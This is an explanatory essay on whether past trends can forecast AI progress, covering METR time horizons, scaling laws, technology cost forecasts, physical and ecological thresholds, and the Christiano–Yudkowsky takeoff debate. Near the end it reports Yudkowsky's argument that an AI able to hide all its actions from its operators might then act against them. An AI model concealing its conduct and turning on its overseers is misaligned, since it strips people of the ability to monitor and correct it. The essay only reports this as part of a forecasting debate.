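# Whether past trends can predict AI progress: thresholds, jumps and changes of pace in growing systems

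## What counts as a break in a trend

Many forecasts of artificial intelligence (AI) are made by fitting a curve to past measurements and extending it. One widely shared curve comes from METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed skilled people on software tasks and gave the same tasks to AI systems released since 2019. They found that the length of task the best systems could complete had doubled about every seven months. If the trend continued, they estimated, AI systems would be able to do a month of human software work (167 working hours) sometime between mid-2028 and mid-2031. They also warned that the trend might change.

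A break in a trend is any lasting departure from the curve that fitted the past, such as a speed-up or a stall. Suppose AI systems can handle two-hour tasks, and the length of task they can handle doubles every seven months. Reaching month-long tasks, or 167 working hours, would take about 6.4 doublings, or 45 months. If the doubling time dropped to four months, it would take 26 months. If progress stalled for good at 100 hours, the systems would never handle month-long tasks.

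### Three growth curves

Three equations cover most of the curves people fit to growing things. In each, x is the size of the thing, x′ is how fast it is growing, and the other letters are constants.

In **exponential growth** (x′ = gx), a quantity x grows in proportion to its size, so its percentage growth rate g and its doubling time, about 0.69/g, stay constant.

**Hyperbolic growth** follows x′ = ax^(1+b), with b above zero. The percentage growth rate is ax^b, which rises with x, so each doubling takes less time than the last. When b = 1, each takes half as long as the one before. The doubling times add up to a finite total, so the curve reaches infinity at t = 1/(a·b·x₀^b), where x₀ is the starting size. If x₀ = 1, a = 0.1 per year and b = 1, the doublings take 5 years, 2.5 years, 1.25 years and so on, and the curve reaches infinity in year 10. No real quantity becomes infinite, so a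 hyperbolic fit must fail before then, though it can be accurate for a long time first.

**S-curve, or logistic, growth** follows x′ = gx(1 − x/K), where K is a ceiling. While x is far below K, the bracket is close to 1 and growth is almost exponential. As x rises, doublings take longer. Going from a quarter of the ceiling to half of it takes 58% longer than the earliest doublings did, and once x reaches half the ceiling, it never doubles again.

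Exponential, hyperbolic and S-shaped curves look alike early on. For example, all three might start at two hours with a doubling time of about seven months, with each hyperbolic doubling taking 10% less time than the last and the S-curve levelling off at 100 hours. The hyperbolic curve then reaches 16 hours after 19 months, the exponential after 21 and the S-curve after 23. Scatter in the measurements could easily hide gaps of that size. At 70 months, the S-curve is at 95 hours, the exponential is at 2,048 hours (about a working year), and the hyperbolic curve has reached infinity.

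So the choice of curve matters a great deal, and past data may not settle it. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an exponential fitted the data up to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. METR rejects the logistic curve, which is S-shaped, because it has seen no slowing and because tiny differences in data from the early part of the curve produce wildly different ceilings. *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (2026) nevertheless fits an S-curve to METR's data. It hypothesizes that the underlying language models had levelled off, and that training them to reason through problems kept overall capability growing for a while longer. The paper presents this fit more as an estimate of where the curve turns than as a forecast. METR seems right that nobody can infer a ceiling from the early part of an S-curve, but for the same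 reason, a good exponential fit is very weak evidence that there is no ceiling further up.

### Four kinds of break

Breaks differ in what they do to a forecast. The table applies each kind to the two-hour system.

| Kind of break | Example | Months until 167-hour tasks |
|---|---|---|
| None | Doubling every seven months | 45 |
| Jump in level | An eight-hour system arrives when the curve predicted two hours; the old pace then resumes | 31 |
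| Change of pace | The doubling time drops to four months and stays there | 26 |
| Change in the form of the curve | Each doubling takes 10% less time than the last | 34 |
| Levelling off | Growth approaches a ceiling of 100 hours | Never |

A discontinuity is a single jump ahead of trend, usually measured in years of progress at the earlier rate. The jump in the table equals two doublings, or 14 months of progress. The lead stays at 14 months because the old pace resumes after the jump, whereas a change to a faster pace produces a lead that keeps growing.

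A single surprising data point is not enough to tell which of these has happened. Kwa and colleagues found that OpenAI's o3 was further above their long-run trend than chance would easily explain, but they said only that the trend may have become faster.

A change of form is harder still to date, because it may not happen on a particular day. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025), a paper on combining test scores, detects accelerations by looking for a single breakpoint. Epoch AI, the research group behind the method, concedes that real accelerations might be more continuous. If a quantity has always grown hyperbolically, its growth never changes form, and a break appears only when later data are compared with an exponential fitted to its early years.

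### The measure behind the curve

Whether a trend has broken also depends on what is being measured. There is no agreed measure of AI progress, but two recur in this debate.

METR's time horizon begins with people. Professionals attempt each task, and METR takes an average (the geometric mean) of the successful times as the task's length, t. An AI system then attempts the tasks several times each. Its success rate falls as tasks get longer, and Kwa and colleagues fit that fall with the formula

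p = σ(β(log h − log t)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ turns any number into a probability, and β sets how steeply success falls off as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is h, because when a task's length equals h, the expression in brackets is zero and the chance of success is 50%. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the same curve gives an 80% chance of success.

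The horizon expresses how hard a task is, not how long the AI system runs, which is usually several times less than a person needs. The tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity that a program can score. METR suggests thinking of a two-hour task as two hours' work for a new hire or freelancer, since someone who already knows the project would often be quicker. The 50% success rate at the horizon is an average across tasks, and results on individual tasks vary. On tasks of about its horizon length, GPT-5 always succeeded on roughly a third, always failed on another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

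The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) takes a different route. It combines many benchmarks, meaning standard tests for AI models, into one score per model; Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 of them. A single benchmark is informative only for a short while, since very weak models all score near zero and very strong ones all score near 100%. The formula in Epoch AI's *Methodology* is

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

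where C is the model's capability (its ECI), D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates models near that difficulty. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. On ARC-AGI, a set of abstract puzzles with a steep slope, about 13 points of ECI take a model from 20% to 80%. On the shallower WeirdML the same climb takes about 35. Epoch estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together from the scores alone, then sets the scale so that Claude 3.5 Sonnet stands at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

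Those two numbers are arbitrary, so GPT-5 is not 15% more capable than Claude 3.5 Sonnet in any meaningful sense. Differences between scores are meant to be meaningful, though. According to Epoch AI's *FAQ*, a rise from 100 to 110 is in theory as impressive as one from 140 to 150, and five points roughly matched one doubling of METR's horizon when the index launched.

If five points on the ECI equal one doubling of the time horizon, then a straight line on the ECI and an exponential on the time horizon show the same progress on two scales. Lewis (2026) writes in *General capability* that the two best-known charts differ mainly in their axes, though one appears to show steady growth and the other runaway growth. Measured in hours, each doubling adds as much as all the growth before it. Lewis notes that Claude Opus 4.6 had more than twice the horizon of Opus 4.5, so anyone who treats hours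 as units of capability has to conclude that this one version update was a bigger advance than the whole previous history of computing, which hardly anyone believes.

Taking logarithms removes that absurdity but doesn't guarantee that equal steps on the scale are equal increases in difficulty. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. They found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from a 3-minute horizon to a 30-minute one is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold gains. Progress through the 2-to-30-minute range could look like a jump even if the underlying advance was ordinary. Nguyen and Fithian do not dispute the overall exponential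 growth, and they do not use release dates to estimate each horizon.

The choice of tasks can also create breaks. *ai benchmarking has a y axis problem*, an essay on reading such charts, discusses a 20-point jump on FrontierMath, which then had 300 hard mathematics problems. The jump could reflect a real acceleration in mathematical ability, or the model could have picked up one skill that unlocked 60 similar problems. The essay exempts time horizons from this concern, on the ground that hours are a natural unit. Lewis disagrees, because the time people need seems to rise very steeply as a task gets harder for them, which would make horizons grow exponentially even if ability rose in a straight line. He also notes that METR's original suite combines very short tasks with much longer ones. If the longer ones separate strong systems from weak ones more sharply, steady progress will look like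 an acceleration where the two sets meet, and he suspects that something like this contributed to an apparent acceleration in 2024.

The join between old and new measurements matters again because METR has changed its tasks. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's measurements in November 2026. The new version adds more open-ended tasks and tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Anyone who sees a bend between the old and new measurements needs to rule out the change in tasks as the cause before treating it as a change in AI progress.

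An extrapolation can also fail without a break in the measured trend, because the metric can stay on its curve while the thing people wanted to predict does not follow it. The writer Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that this is happening. He says data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in real research work than extensions of METR's curve imply.

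### Thresholds

A smooth trend can break when a system crosses a threshold, a value of some slowly changing quantity at which the system's behaviour changes in kind. The nuclear chain reaction is a clear example. A neutron splits a uranium nucleus, which releases two or three more neutrons. Some of those escape or are absorbed without causing a split, and the rest split more nuclei. If each neutron leads on average to k neutrons in the next generation, the number of neutrons changes by a factor of k^n after n generations.

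Over a thousand generations, the number shrinks about 23,000-fold at k = 0.99 and grows about 21,000-fold at k = 1.01. A 2% difference in k makes the outcomes almost 500 million times apart. As someone adds fuel, k can rise steadily from 0.99 to 1.01, with no jump at 1, yet every reaction dies out when k is below 1 and grows until something stops it when k is above 1.

Someone who charted only the number of neutrons would have trouble predicting the threshold. Below it, a single stray neutron starts a chain that totals 1 + k + k² + … = 1/(1 − k) neutrons, counting itself. That is 10 at k = 0.9, 100 at k = 0.99 and 1,000 at k = 0.999. The total climbs faster and faster as k rises, but stays finite until k reaches 1. A straight line through the early totals would fail badly, while a straight line through k would have given the right date for the threshold. Successful extrapolation here depends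 on knowing to extrapolate k and knowing that the threshold is at k = 1.

### Phase transitions

In physics, a phase transition is a change in the state of a material at a threshold of temperature, pressure or some similar quantity. Some transitions are abrupt. When water freezes at 0 °C under ordinary pressure, its volume jumps by about 9% and it gives off a large amount of heat without getting any colder. Even an abrupt transition need not happen at the threshold, since very pure water can stay liquid tens of degrees below freezing until something sets off the first crystal.

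Other phase transitions are continuous. As iron heats up, its magnetisation falls to zero at about 770 °C without a jump. The break is in the shape of the curve, which gets steeper up to that temperature and is flat at zero above it. Both kinds of transition are perfectly sharp only in an infinitely large system. A glass of water, with about 10^25 molecules, is large enough for the change to look sharp, but in a small cluster of molecules it is blurred.

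A nuclear pile that passes k = 1 crosses a threshold without changing its state of matter, so this is not a phase transition in this sense. The mathematics is similar to that of a continuous phase transition, though, because the chance that one neutron starts an endless chain reaction is zero up to k = 1 and rises smoothly from there. The term is used even more loosely for economies, or for AI progress as a whole. Physicists have derived sharp transitions for certain idealised neural networks, where the term can be literal. Elsewhere it usually just means that something changed quickly, and there is no agreed counterpart to temperature and no theory for predicting where the threshold lies. The analogy is good evidence that smooth causes can have abrupt effects, but it doesn't show whether AI has such a threshold or how close it is.

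## The case for extrapolating past trends

People who extrapolate AI trends can accept that thresholds exist. They claim that technology trends usually last long enough to be useful for forecasting, so anyone who predicts a break in one should have a specific reason. The best evidence for this comes from outside AI, in the costs of ordinary products, where researchers can check thousands of forecasts against decades of prices.

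### How well trends have predicted costs

In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) gathered yearly costs and production volumes for 62 technologies, mostly chemicals, computer hardware and energy, with 10 to 39 years of data on each. They tested six formulas by hindcasting, which meant fitting each formula to the data available up to some past year and comparing its forecast with what happened next. This is a much harder test than fitting a curve to the whole record. One of the six formulas fitted the past well but forecast so badly that they dropped it.

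The two most familiar formulas are Moore's law and Wright's law. Under the general form of Moore's law, a product's cost falls by a constant percentage each year. Under Wright's law, which Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, cost falls by a constant percentage each time the total number ever produced doubles. Wright's law gave the best forecasts, and Moore's law was close behind. Forecast accuracy varied about ten times more between technologies than between formulas.

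Computing turned out to be unusual only in its speed. Beer and offshore gas pipelines also follow Moore's law, just more slowly.

The forecasts were still rough. Using solar costs up to 2009, Nagy and colleagues projected that electricity from home solar systems would cost 6 cents per kilowatt-hour in 2020, with a typical error range of 3 to 12 cents. For 2030 they projected 2 cents, with a range of 0.4 to 11 cents, so the top of the range was nearly thirty times the bottom.

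### How wrong to expect a forecast to be

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how such errors should grow. They treat the logarithm of a technology's cost, y, as a random walk with drift:

y(t) = y(t−1) + μ + n(t)

Here μ is the drift, or average yearly change, and n(t) is a random shock with standard deviation σ. The shocks last, so if a product gets unexpectedly cheap this year, next year's change starts from the lower cost. The forecaster therefore estimates the drift as the average change over the last m years and adds it to the latest cost once for each year ahead.

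Two things push the forecast off course. New shocks accumulate, which adds σ²τ to the variance of a forecast τ years ahead. The forecaster has also misjudged the drift, since m years of data give an estimate with variance σ²/m. That mistake repeats every year, so it adds σ²τ²/m. Together:

variance of the error = σ²(τ + τ²/m)

With five years of data, the typical error of a forecast five years ahead is σ√(5 + 25/5), or about 3.2σ. Ten years ahead, it is σ√(10 + 100/5), or about 5.5σ, and two-thirds of the error variance comes from misjudging the drift. Thirty years of data would cut the typical ten-year error to about 3.7σ.

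Farmer and Lafond checked this on 53 technologies, making 6,391 forecasts up to 20 years ahead, each based on only the previous five yearly changes. Errors grew as forecasts reached further ahead, much as the formula predicts, but squared errors were about twice as large as expected, even after allowing for the need to estimate σ as well. The likely reason is that good years tend to follow good years, so shocks cancel out less than independent ones would. When they added this to the model, it matched the errors well.

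The price per watt of solar panels had fallen by about 10% a year since 1980, with σ around 0.15. On the simple formula, the chance that panels would cost at least as much in 2030 as in 2013 is a little over 1%. Correcting for correlated shocks raises it to about 5%, the figure Farmer and Lafond give.

Fast-improving technologies are also harder to forecast. Across the 53 technologies, σ was roughly 0.02 plus three-quarters of the yearly rate of improvement (in logarithms). DNA sequencing was the extreme case, with a rate of 0.84 and a σ of 0.83. A ten-year forecast from five years of such data would put the fall in costs at about 4,400-fold, with a typical error of about 95-fold in either direction, so a forecaster could be fairly confident that sequencing would get much cheaper but would have little idea how much.

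METR's time horizon doubles every seven months, which is faster than any of these costs fell. Nobody has shown that the same relation between speed of improvement and forecast error holds for AI. If it did, a forecast based on six years of data would typically be off by about two years in either direction for a date four and a half years ahead. Kwa and colleagues' three-year window for month-long tasks would then be too narrow.

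### Why progress tends to be smooth

Most measures of a technology combine many separate advances. If a product's cost depends equally on 100 components whose prices move independently, the typical percentage surprise in the total is a tenth of that in one component, because most of the surprises cancel out. A leading AI model likewise depends on chips, data, training methods and a lot of software, so one clever idea usually changes the overall result only a little. Surprises cancel out this way only if they are independent, and a chip shortage would affect everything at once.

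Trends can also outlast the techniques behind them. Each technique may follow its own S-curve, but if a new one takes off as the old one levels off, overall progress can stay close to exponential. Computers moved from relays to vacuum tubes, then to transistors and integrated circuits, while calculation kept getting cheaper. If reasoning training did take over from language models that had levelled off, as *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* suggests, extrapolators can reply that long trends normally continue this way, though the next technique may not arrive in time.

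Steady growth in inputs is the third source of smoothness, and it explains why Moore's and Wright's laws forecast about equally well. Nagy and colleagues found that production tends to grow exponentially. If total production x grows as e^(gt), and cost falls as x^(−w), as in Wright's law, then cost falls as e^(−wgt), which is Moore's law. For example, if each doubling of production cuts costs by 20%, and production doubles every three years, costs fall by about 7% a year.

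The follow-up *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) found that when one law's forecast was wrong, the other's was usually wrong in the same direction and by a similar amount. It is therefore hard to tell from the historical record whether progress comes with time or with effort, because effort has nearly always grown over time.

### Neural scaling laws

AI's counterpart to Wright's law is a set of formulas called neural scaling laws, which relate a neural network's errors to its size, its training data and the computation used to train it. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained language models across a wide range of sizes and measured their loss, a score for how badly a model predicts the next piece of text. Loss fell as a power of model size, data and computation, and some trends spanned more than seven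 orders of magnitude. When they divided computation in the best way, loss fell roughly as computation to the power −0.05, so ten times the computation cut loss by about 11%.

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, revised the recipe. They found that developers had been making models too large for the amount of text they trained on, and that size and data should grow in equal proportion. Their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), beat the 280-billion-parameter Gopher using about the same training computation and over four times as much text. They fitted the formula

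loss = E + A/N^0.34 + B/D^0.28

where N is the number of parameters, D is the amount of text, A and B are constants, and E is a floor that no amount of scaling removes. Ten times the computation allows about 3.2 times as many parameters and 3.2 times as much text, which shrinks the last two terms by about 32% and 28%.

These formulas can predict progress over time only when combined with a forecast of computation. Sevilla and Roldán of Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the computation used to train leading models was growing four- to fivefold a year, or tenfold about every 18 months. At that rate, either formula predicts that loss will fall smoothly with time, for the same reason that Wright's law turns into Moore's law when production grows exponentially.

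In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review of forecasting methods published by the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) count scaling laws among the inputs with real predictive value, along with trends in computation and investment. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) mainly as AI that can do most economically valuable work at or above human level. They used language models to write most of the text and checked it themselves, so the review is useful as a summary of the literature, and it contains no new test of scaling laws.

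The formulas of 2020 and 2022 also cover less of AI development than they once did. They describe pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Since 2024, developers have put much more computation into reinforcement learning and into letting models reason for longer before they answer, and neither formula includes these. We also can't work out from a forecast of loss which tasks a model will be able to do. Scaling laws are good evidence that one important part of progress has been smooth, but we can't use them to predict when an AI system will manage a month of software work.

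### The slightly worse version comes first

In 2018, Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, gave a more general argument for continuity. A worse version of something is easier to build than a better one, so it usually comes first. And a slightly worse AGI would affect the world almost as much as AGI itself. If both claims are true, AI will transform the economy before anyone builds AGI, and the final step will look like a continuation of what came before.

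Competition is a major reason to expect past trends to continue. Suppose a system that could do all of an accountant's work would earn $10 billion a year, and one that could do 80% of it would earn $5 billion. A company has a strong incentive to sell the 80% system as soon as it works, because waiting for the full version would risk losing business to rivals. The revenue then pays for further improvements. Competition also means that many well-funded teams are looking for improvements, so an easy change that doubles performance is unlikely to go unnoticed for years.

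On this view, jumps should happen mostly where few people are trying, or where a partial version is worthless. Christiano regards nuclear weapons as the biggest exception to his rule, and they fit the second description because a device that falls just short of a runaway chain reaction does not work as a bomb.

Human evolution looks like another exception. Chimpanzees have brains built on much the same plan as ours but no science or industry, so a modest improvement in an AI system might also produce an enormous change in what it can do. Christiano replies that evolution was not selecting for the ability to do science, whereas AI developers do select for usefulness. He therefore expects an AI system at the chimpanzee stage to be far more useful than a chimpanzee.

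Christiano expects the economy to grow much faster than it does today. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, an essay on his dispute with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, world output now doubles about every 25 years, and Christiano expects it to double within four years before it ever doubles within one. That means annual growth would rise from about 3% to 19%, and later to 100%. Anyone who extended the past century's growth would miss this acceleration. Christiano's argument therefore supports extrapolating from recent data and watching for a change of pace much more than it supports assuming a constant pace. He also gives a sudden takeoff about one chance in three.

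The claim about impact is the weaker half of the argument. The 80% system might earn close to nothing if employers had to pay an accountant to check everything it did, and most of the value would then come all at once with the last 20%. Whether this happens with AI depends on the job. The argument seems right for much of the economy, because many companies can sell help with parts of a job long before they can replace the worker. It seems weaker for tasks where one mistake ruins the whole result.

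### Whether AI belongs with these technologies

The technologies in the cost studies may look predictable partly because of how researchers chose them. Nagy and colleagues used whatever data they could find, and people tend to keep long records of products that sell. Production rarely fell much for any technology in their database. Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and removed 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen, including crude oil, corn and nuclear power. They judged this on the whole record, including years after a forecast would have been made. A technology whose costs fell for ten years and then rose for ten could therefore be removed, and the study would not count the failure of a forecast based on the first ten years.

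In their defence, Farmer and Lafond set out to study technologies that are improving, and AI has been one. They repeated the analysis many times with half the technologies removed at random, and the errors grew with time in the same way, so no small group of products drives the result. But this check can't account for technologies that never entered the database, and the hindcasts probably make trends look somewhat more durable than they are.

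The drift raises a similar worry, because forecasters estimate it from recent years and the formula assumes that the years ahead belong to the same regime. Farmer and Lafond accept that trends sometimes change. Their data contain several clear cases, and their results already include the errors those caused. In a more direct test, they found that errors shrank as they lengthened the window of past data from 4 years to 16, by about as much as a constant drift would imply. If drifts kept changing, forecasts based on a short recent window would have done best, because older data would have been misleading.

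That is good evidence that drifts are fairly stable over a decade or two, but the evidence for longer periods is mixed. Beyond about 11 years, progress tended to be slightly slower than forecast, though few technologies had records long enough to test this. However, Farmer and Lafond cite studies in which computers improved faster than exponentially over long periods, and they suggest that Moore's law may be a reasonable approximation only for about 50 years or less.

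AI forecasts have a much thinner track record. METR's series begins with systems from 2019, and Sarma and colleagues point out that AGI forecasting lacks resolved forecasts, past predictions whose known outcomes can show how much to trust the method. AI forecasters can use the error formula from the cost studies, but those studies can't show that it applies to AI. Also, none of the products they covered took over the work of improving itself, as AI might.

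The most serious problem is that the inputs may not keep growing at the same rate. If cost really depends on total production, slower growth in production slows progress even though Wright's law still holds. In the earlier example, costs fell by 7% a year because total production doubled every three years. If it doubled every ten years, they would fall by about 2% a year. The same applies to scaling laws. If growth in training computation dropped from 4.5-fold a year to 1.5-fold, the next tenfold increase in computation would take nearly six years instead of a year and a half.

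Extrapolating growth in inputs can give poor forecasts. Farmer and Lafond noted in 2015 that if solar energy simply kept growing on its past trend, it would supply 20% of the world's energy by 2027. They warned that production seemed more likely than cost to depart from an exponential trend, and it did. In 2024 solar supplied only about 7% of the world's electricity, and electricity is only about a fifth of the energy people use.

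Sarma and colleagues say their analysis largely assumes that investment and scaling will continue. They list several things that could prevent this, including a technical plateau, tighter credit, shortages of computing power, a public backlash and regulation.

Extrapolators can reply that inputs are easier to predict than discoveries. Companies announce spending plans and order chips well before they train a model, and data centres take years to build. Sarma and colleagues add that investors are making informed bets with their own money. This is a fair point for the next two or three years, about as far ahead as spending plans reach. For later years, a forecaster would do better to forecast the inputs separately and then estimate the capabilities they would produce, because extrapolating a curve of capability against time implicitly assumes that spending will keep growing.

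## The case that thresholds break trends

Solar panels and computer chips got cheaper at a fairly steady rate for decades, but a steady record doesn't rule out a threshold later. Some systems change very little as they approach a threshold, then change completely once they cross it. People who expect a break in AI progress argue that AI may be such a system, citing cases from physics, ecology and human evolution.

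### "More is different"

The physicist Philip Anderson gave the idea its best-known statement in *More Is Different* (1972). He accepted that all ordinary matter obeys the same basic laws, but denied that someone who knows those laws can predict from them how large collections of particles will behave.

His simplest example is ammonia, a pyramid-shaped molecule with one nitrogen atom and three hydrogens. Quantum mechanics lets the nitrogen pass through to the other side, turning the pyramid inside out about 30 billion times a second. Phosphorus trifluoride has the same shape and obeys the same laws, but its atoms are much heavier, and nobody had seen it invert at a measurable rate. Sugar molecules, with about 40 atoms, never turn inside out. The laws treat the two orientations alike, but a large enough molecule stays in one permanently.

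In far larger collections of atoms, the change can be sharp. Matter goes through phase transitions into states with properties that a handful of particles can't have, such as the rigidity of a crystal. These states can be very hard to predict. Anderson points out that physicists had all the basic laws needed to explain superconductivity (the ability of some cold materials to carry electricity without resistance) 30 years before anyone did.

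This is a problem for extrapolation, because even careful measurements of small systems may not show how large ones will behave. It is equally a problem for anyone who claims to know that a threshold is coming, since Anderson thought it was nearly impossible to work out a large system's behaviour in advance. He also warned that there may be no useful parallel between simple physical systems and complex biological or cultural ones. His essay gives good reason to expect surprises, but little support for predicting any particular one.

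### How a clear lake turns murky

Ecology offers an example with a slower and more visible mechanism. Farm runoff and sewage add nutrients to a lake, which feed algae. *Alternative Equilibria in Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, Hosper and colleagues, 1993) explains how plants on the lake bed limit the algae's growth. The plants keep mud in place, take up nutrients, and give tiny algae-eating animals shelter from fish. While the plants survive, the water stays fairly clear.

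If the water in a shallow lake gets too murky for light to reach the plants, they die. *Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes how the murky state then maintains itself. Without the plants, waves and feeding fish stir up the bare mud, and fish eat the animals that would have eaten the algae. The murky water also blocks the light that new plants need to grow.

Scheffer, Carpenter and colleagues (2001), in *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems*, capture this in one equation:

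x′ = a − bx + r·x^p/(x^p + h^p)

Here x is how murky the water is (strictly, the amount of nutrients held in algae), a is the inflow of nutrients, and b is the rate at which the lake clears itself. The last term is the nutrients the lake recycles internally. It is tiny while x is well below h and climbs towards r once x passes h. The exponent p sets how steep the climb is.

Suppose b, r and h all equal 1 and p is 8. As the inflow doubles from 0.3 to 0.6, the lake's steady level of murkiness rises almost linearly from 0.30 to 0.62. Extending that line gives about 0.69 at an inflow of 0.66. But just above 0.66 the clear state disappears, and murkiness climbs to 1.64. Cutting the inflow back to 0.6 doesn't clear the lake, which now stays murky until the inflow drops below 0.39, an effect ecologists call hysteresis.

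Lake Veluwe in the Netherlands seems to have behaved like this. Its plants disappeared in the late 1960s, when phosphorus was above 0.20 milligrams per litre, and returned in the 1990s, when it was below 0.10. A group of 14 flooded gravel pits at Great Linford in England provides a different kind of evidence. The pits dug wet started out full of silt and were still murky decades later, while those dug dry had stayed clear. In 1987, part of the fish stock was removed from one of the murky pits, which had been without plants for 25 years. The water cleared, plants spread across the pit, and it was still clear when Scheffer and colleagues wrote about it.

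A forecaster who knows that a lake has a threshold may still be unable to predict when the lake will cross it. A hurricane wiped out the plants in Florida's Lake Apopka in 1947 and probably set off the collapse in its water quality, but farming around the lake had already left it vulnerable, and a healthier lake might have recovered from the same storm.

Shallow lakes have long been the standard natural example of a hidden threshold, and a recent review, *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series*, still treats them that way. But the evidence that they have one has weakened. *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns…* (Davidson, Sayer and colleagues, 2023) examined 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. If the lakes had two separate states, averaging several years of data should have sorted them into two groups. The averaged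 data showed a single group, with a stronger link between nutrients and algae. Among the 99 lakes with five years of data, phosphorus explained about 70% of the variation in algae in single years and 83% in five-year averages.

Davidson and colleagues had first checked, on simulated data, that their tests could detect two states. Their study makes it doubtful that most shallow lakes work the way the theory describes. It doesn't rule out that some lakes flip, because the tests also came out negative for simulated lakes that switched only occasionally and then switched back. The dispute over how common thresholds are in nature extends beyond lakes. Norberg, Blenckner and colleagues (2022), in *Failures to disagree are essential for environmental science to effectively influence policy development*, describe it as a locked-in debate, in which each camp keeps publishing the cases that support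 its view.

### How physicists forecast the nuclear chain reaction

The history of nuclear energy is better evidence, because people made forecasts whose outcomes we know. In September 1933 Ernest Rutherford, the leading nuclear physicist of his day, told a scientific meeting in Leicester that anyone who hoped to get power from transforming atoms was "talking moonshine". He had good grounds, because experimenters transformed atoms by firing particles such as protons at them, and nearly all missed, so the process used far more energy than it released. Steadily improving those methods would not have produced a power source.

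Leo Szilard, a Hungarian physicist living in London, read about the speech in *The Times* and started looking for a way round the problem. Neutrons, which James Chadwick had discovered the year before, have no electric charge, so atomic nuclei do not repel them. Szilard realised that if some element gave off two neutrons whenever it absorbed one, a lump of it above a threshold size could sustain a reaction by itself. He applied for a patent in 1934, years before anyone saw a chain reaction.

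But he didn't know which element would do it, or whether any would. He wrongly suspected beryllium, and later indium. On 21 December 1938 he wrote to the British Admiralty, which held his patent, that there no longer seemed to be any need to maintain it. That same week in Berlin, Otto Hahn and Fritz Strassmann were writing up the experiments that revealed that neutrons can split uranium. Several laboratories soon found that the splitting releases extra neutrons. Even then, by Szilard's account, Enrico Fermi, who went on to build the first reactor, put the chance of a chain reaction at only about 10%.

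From then on, the forecast depended on measurement. Fermi's group built test piles of graphite and uranium that were too small to sustain a reaction, and measured how quickly neutrons died away inside them. This let them calculate k, the number of new neutrons each neutron leads to, for an unlimited amount of the same material. Their first result, in 1941, was 0.87. They now knew how far k had to rise, and better designs and purer materials took it above 1 by the summer of 1942.

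They also calculated how big the real pile had to be. As workers stacked it layer by layer in a squash court at the University of Chicago, the physicists took neutron readings. The readings rose faster and faster, which made them hard to extrapolate, so the physicists plotted a quantity based on one divided by the reading, which falls to zero at the threshold. Extending that line put the threshold at about the 57th layer. On 2 December 1942, with 57 layers in place, Fermi's team pulled out the control rods and the reaction sustained itself.

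Rutherford was right about the methods he knew, but Szilard considered a different quantity, which Fermi's group later measured. But we remember Szilard because uranium happened to sustain a chain reaction. If no element had released enough neutrons, his 1933 reasoning would have been just as sound, but no one could have reached a threshold.

### Yudkowsky's argument

Eliezer Yudkowsky has used the Chicago pile to argue about AI since at least 2008, when he debated the economist Robin Hanson on a blog they shared. According to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, Hanson expected AI progress to be gradual, like the agricultural and industrial revolutions. Many people would improve many technologies over decades, and each invention would make others possible, as gears led to steam engines and steam engines to railways.

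Yudkowsky thought that a single AI project could pull far ahead of everyone else. An AI that improves its own design gets better at finding further improvements, so he compared it to a pile of uranium, where a chain reaction grows only if each fission causes, on average, more than one other. Hanson agreed that AI could make the economy grow far faster, but he expected the gains to spread across many firms. He also objected to Yudkowsky's method, because he wanted forecasters to rely on theories that people had already tested on familiar cases, and Yudkowsky's account of self-improvement hadn't been tested that way.

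In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), a written exchange, Paul Christiano argues that a slightly worse version of a powerful AI will come first and will have nearly as much impact. Yudkowsky agrees that a worse version will come first, but argues that it can have 95% of the technology and almost none of the effect. His example is the Chicago pile, the first nuclear reactor. An almost critical pile existed an hour earlier, but the systems that physicists had before then produced hardly any net power. He also notes that AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat a top Go professional in 2016, contained only a small amount of innovation compared with earlier AI and still broke the trend in Go performance.

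He also asks where to find the earlier company that had 95% of Jeff Bezos's ideas and a tenth of Amazon's market value. This example is much weaker. A nearly identical retailer could be worth very little because customers had already gone to Amazon, so its low value wouldn't show whether technology improves smoothly.

The most interesting of Yudkowsky's thresholds depend on an AI system's surroundings. An AI that can hide 95% of what it is doing from its operators would probably get caught if it acted against them, so it has a reason to behave. That reason disappears once it can hide everything, so improving its concealment by a few percentage points may change its behaviour completely. Weaker systems may also have little economic effect because regulators and institutions hold them back. Yudkowsky says that designing a vaccine already takes about a day and most of the remaining delay is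 bureaucratic, so a better vaccine designer would change little.

He therefore expects world output to stay on trend until AI abruptly destroys the world. If he is right, a century of steady growth should not reassure us. But someone who expects no threshold would also predict steady growth, so it can't help us choose between the two views. He needs other evidence for his threshold, and he looks for it mainly in human evolution.

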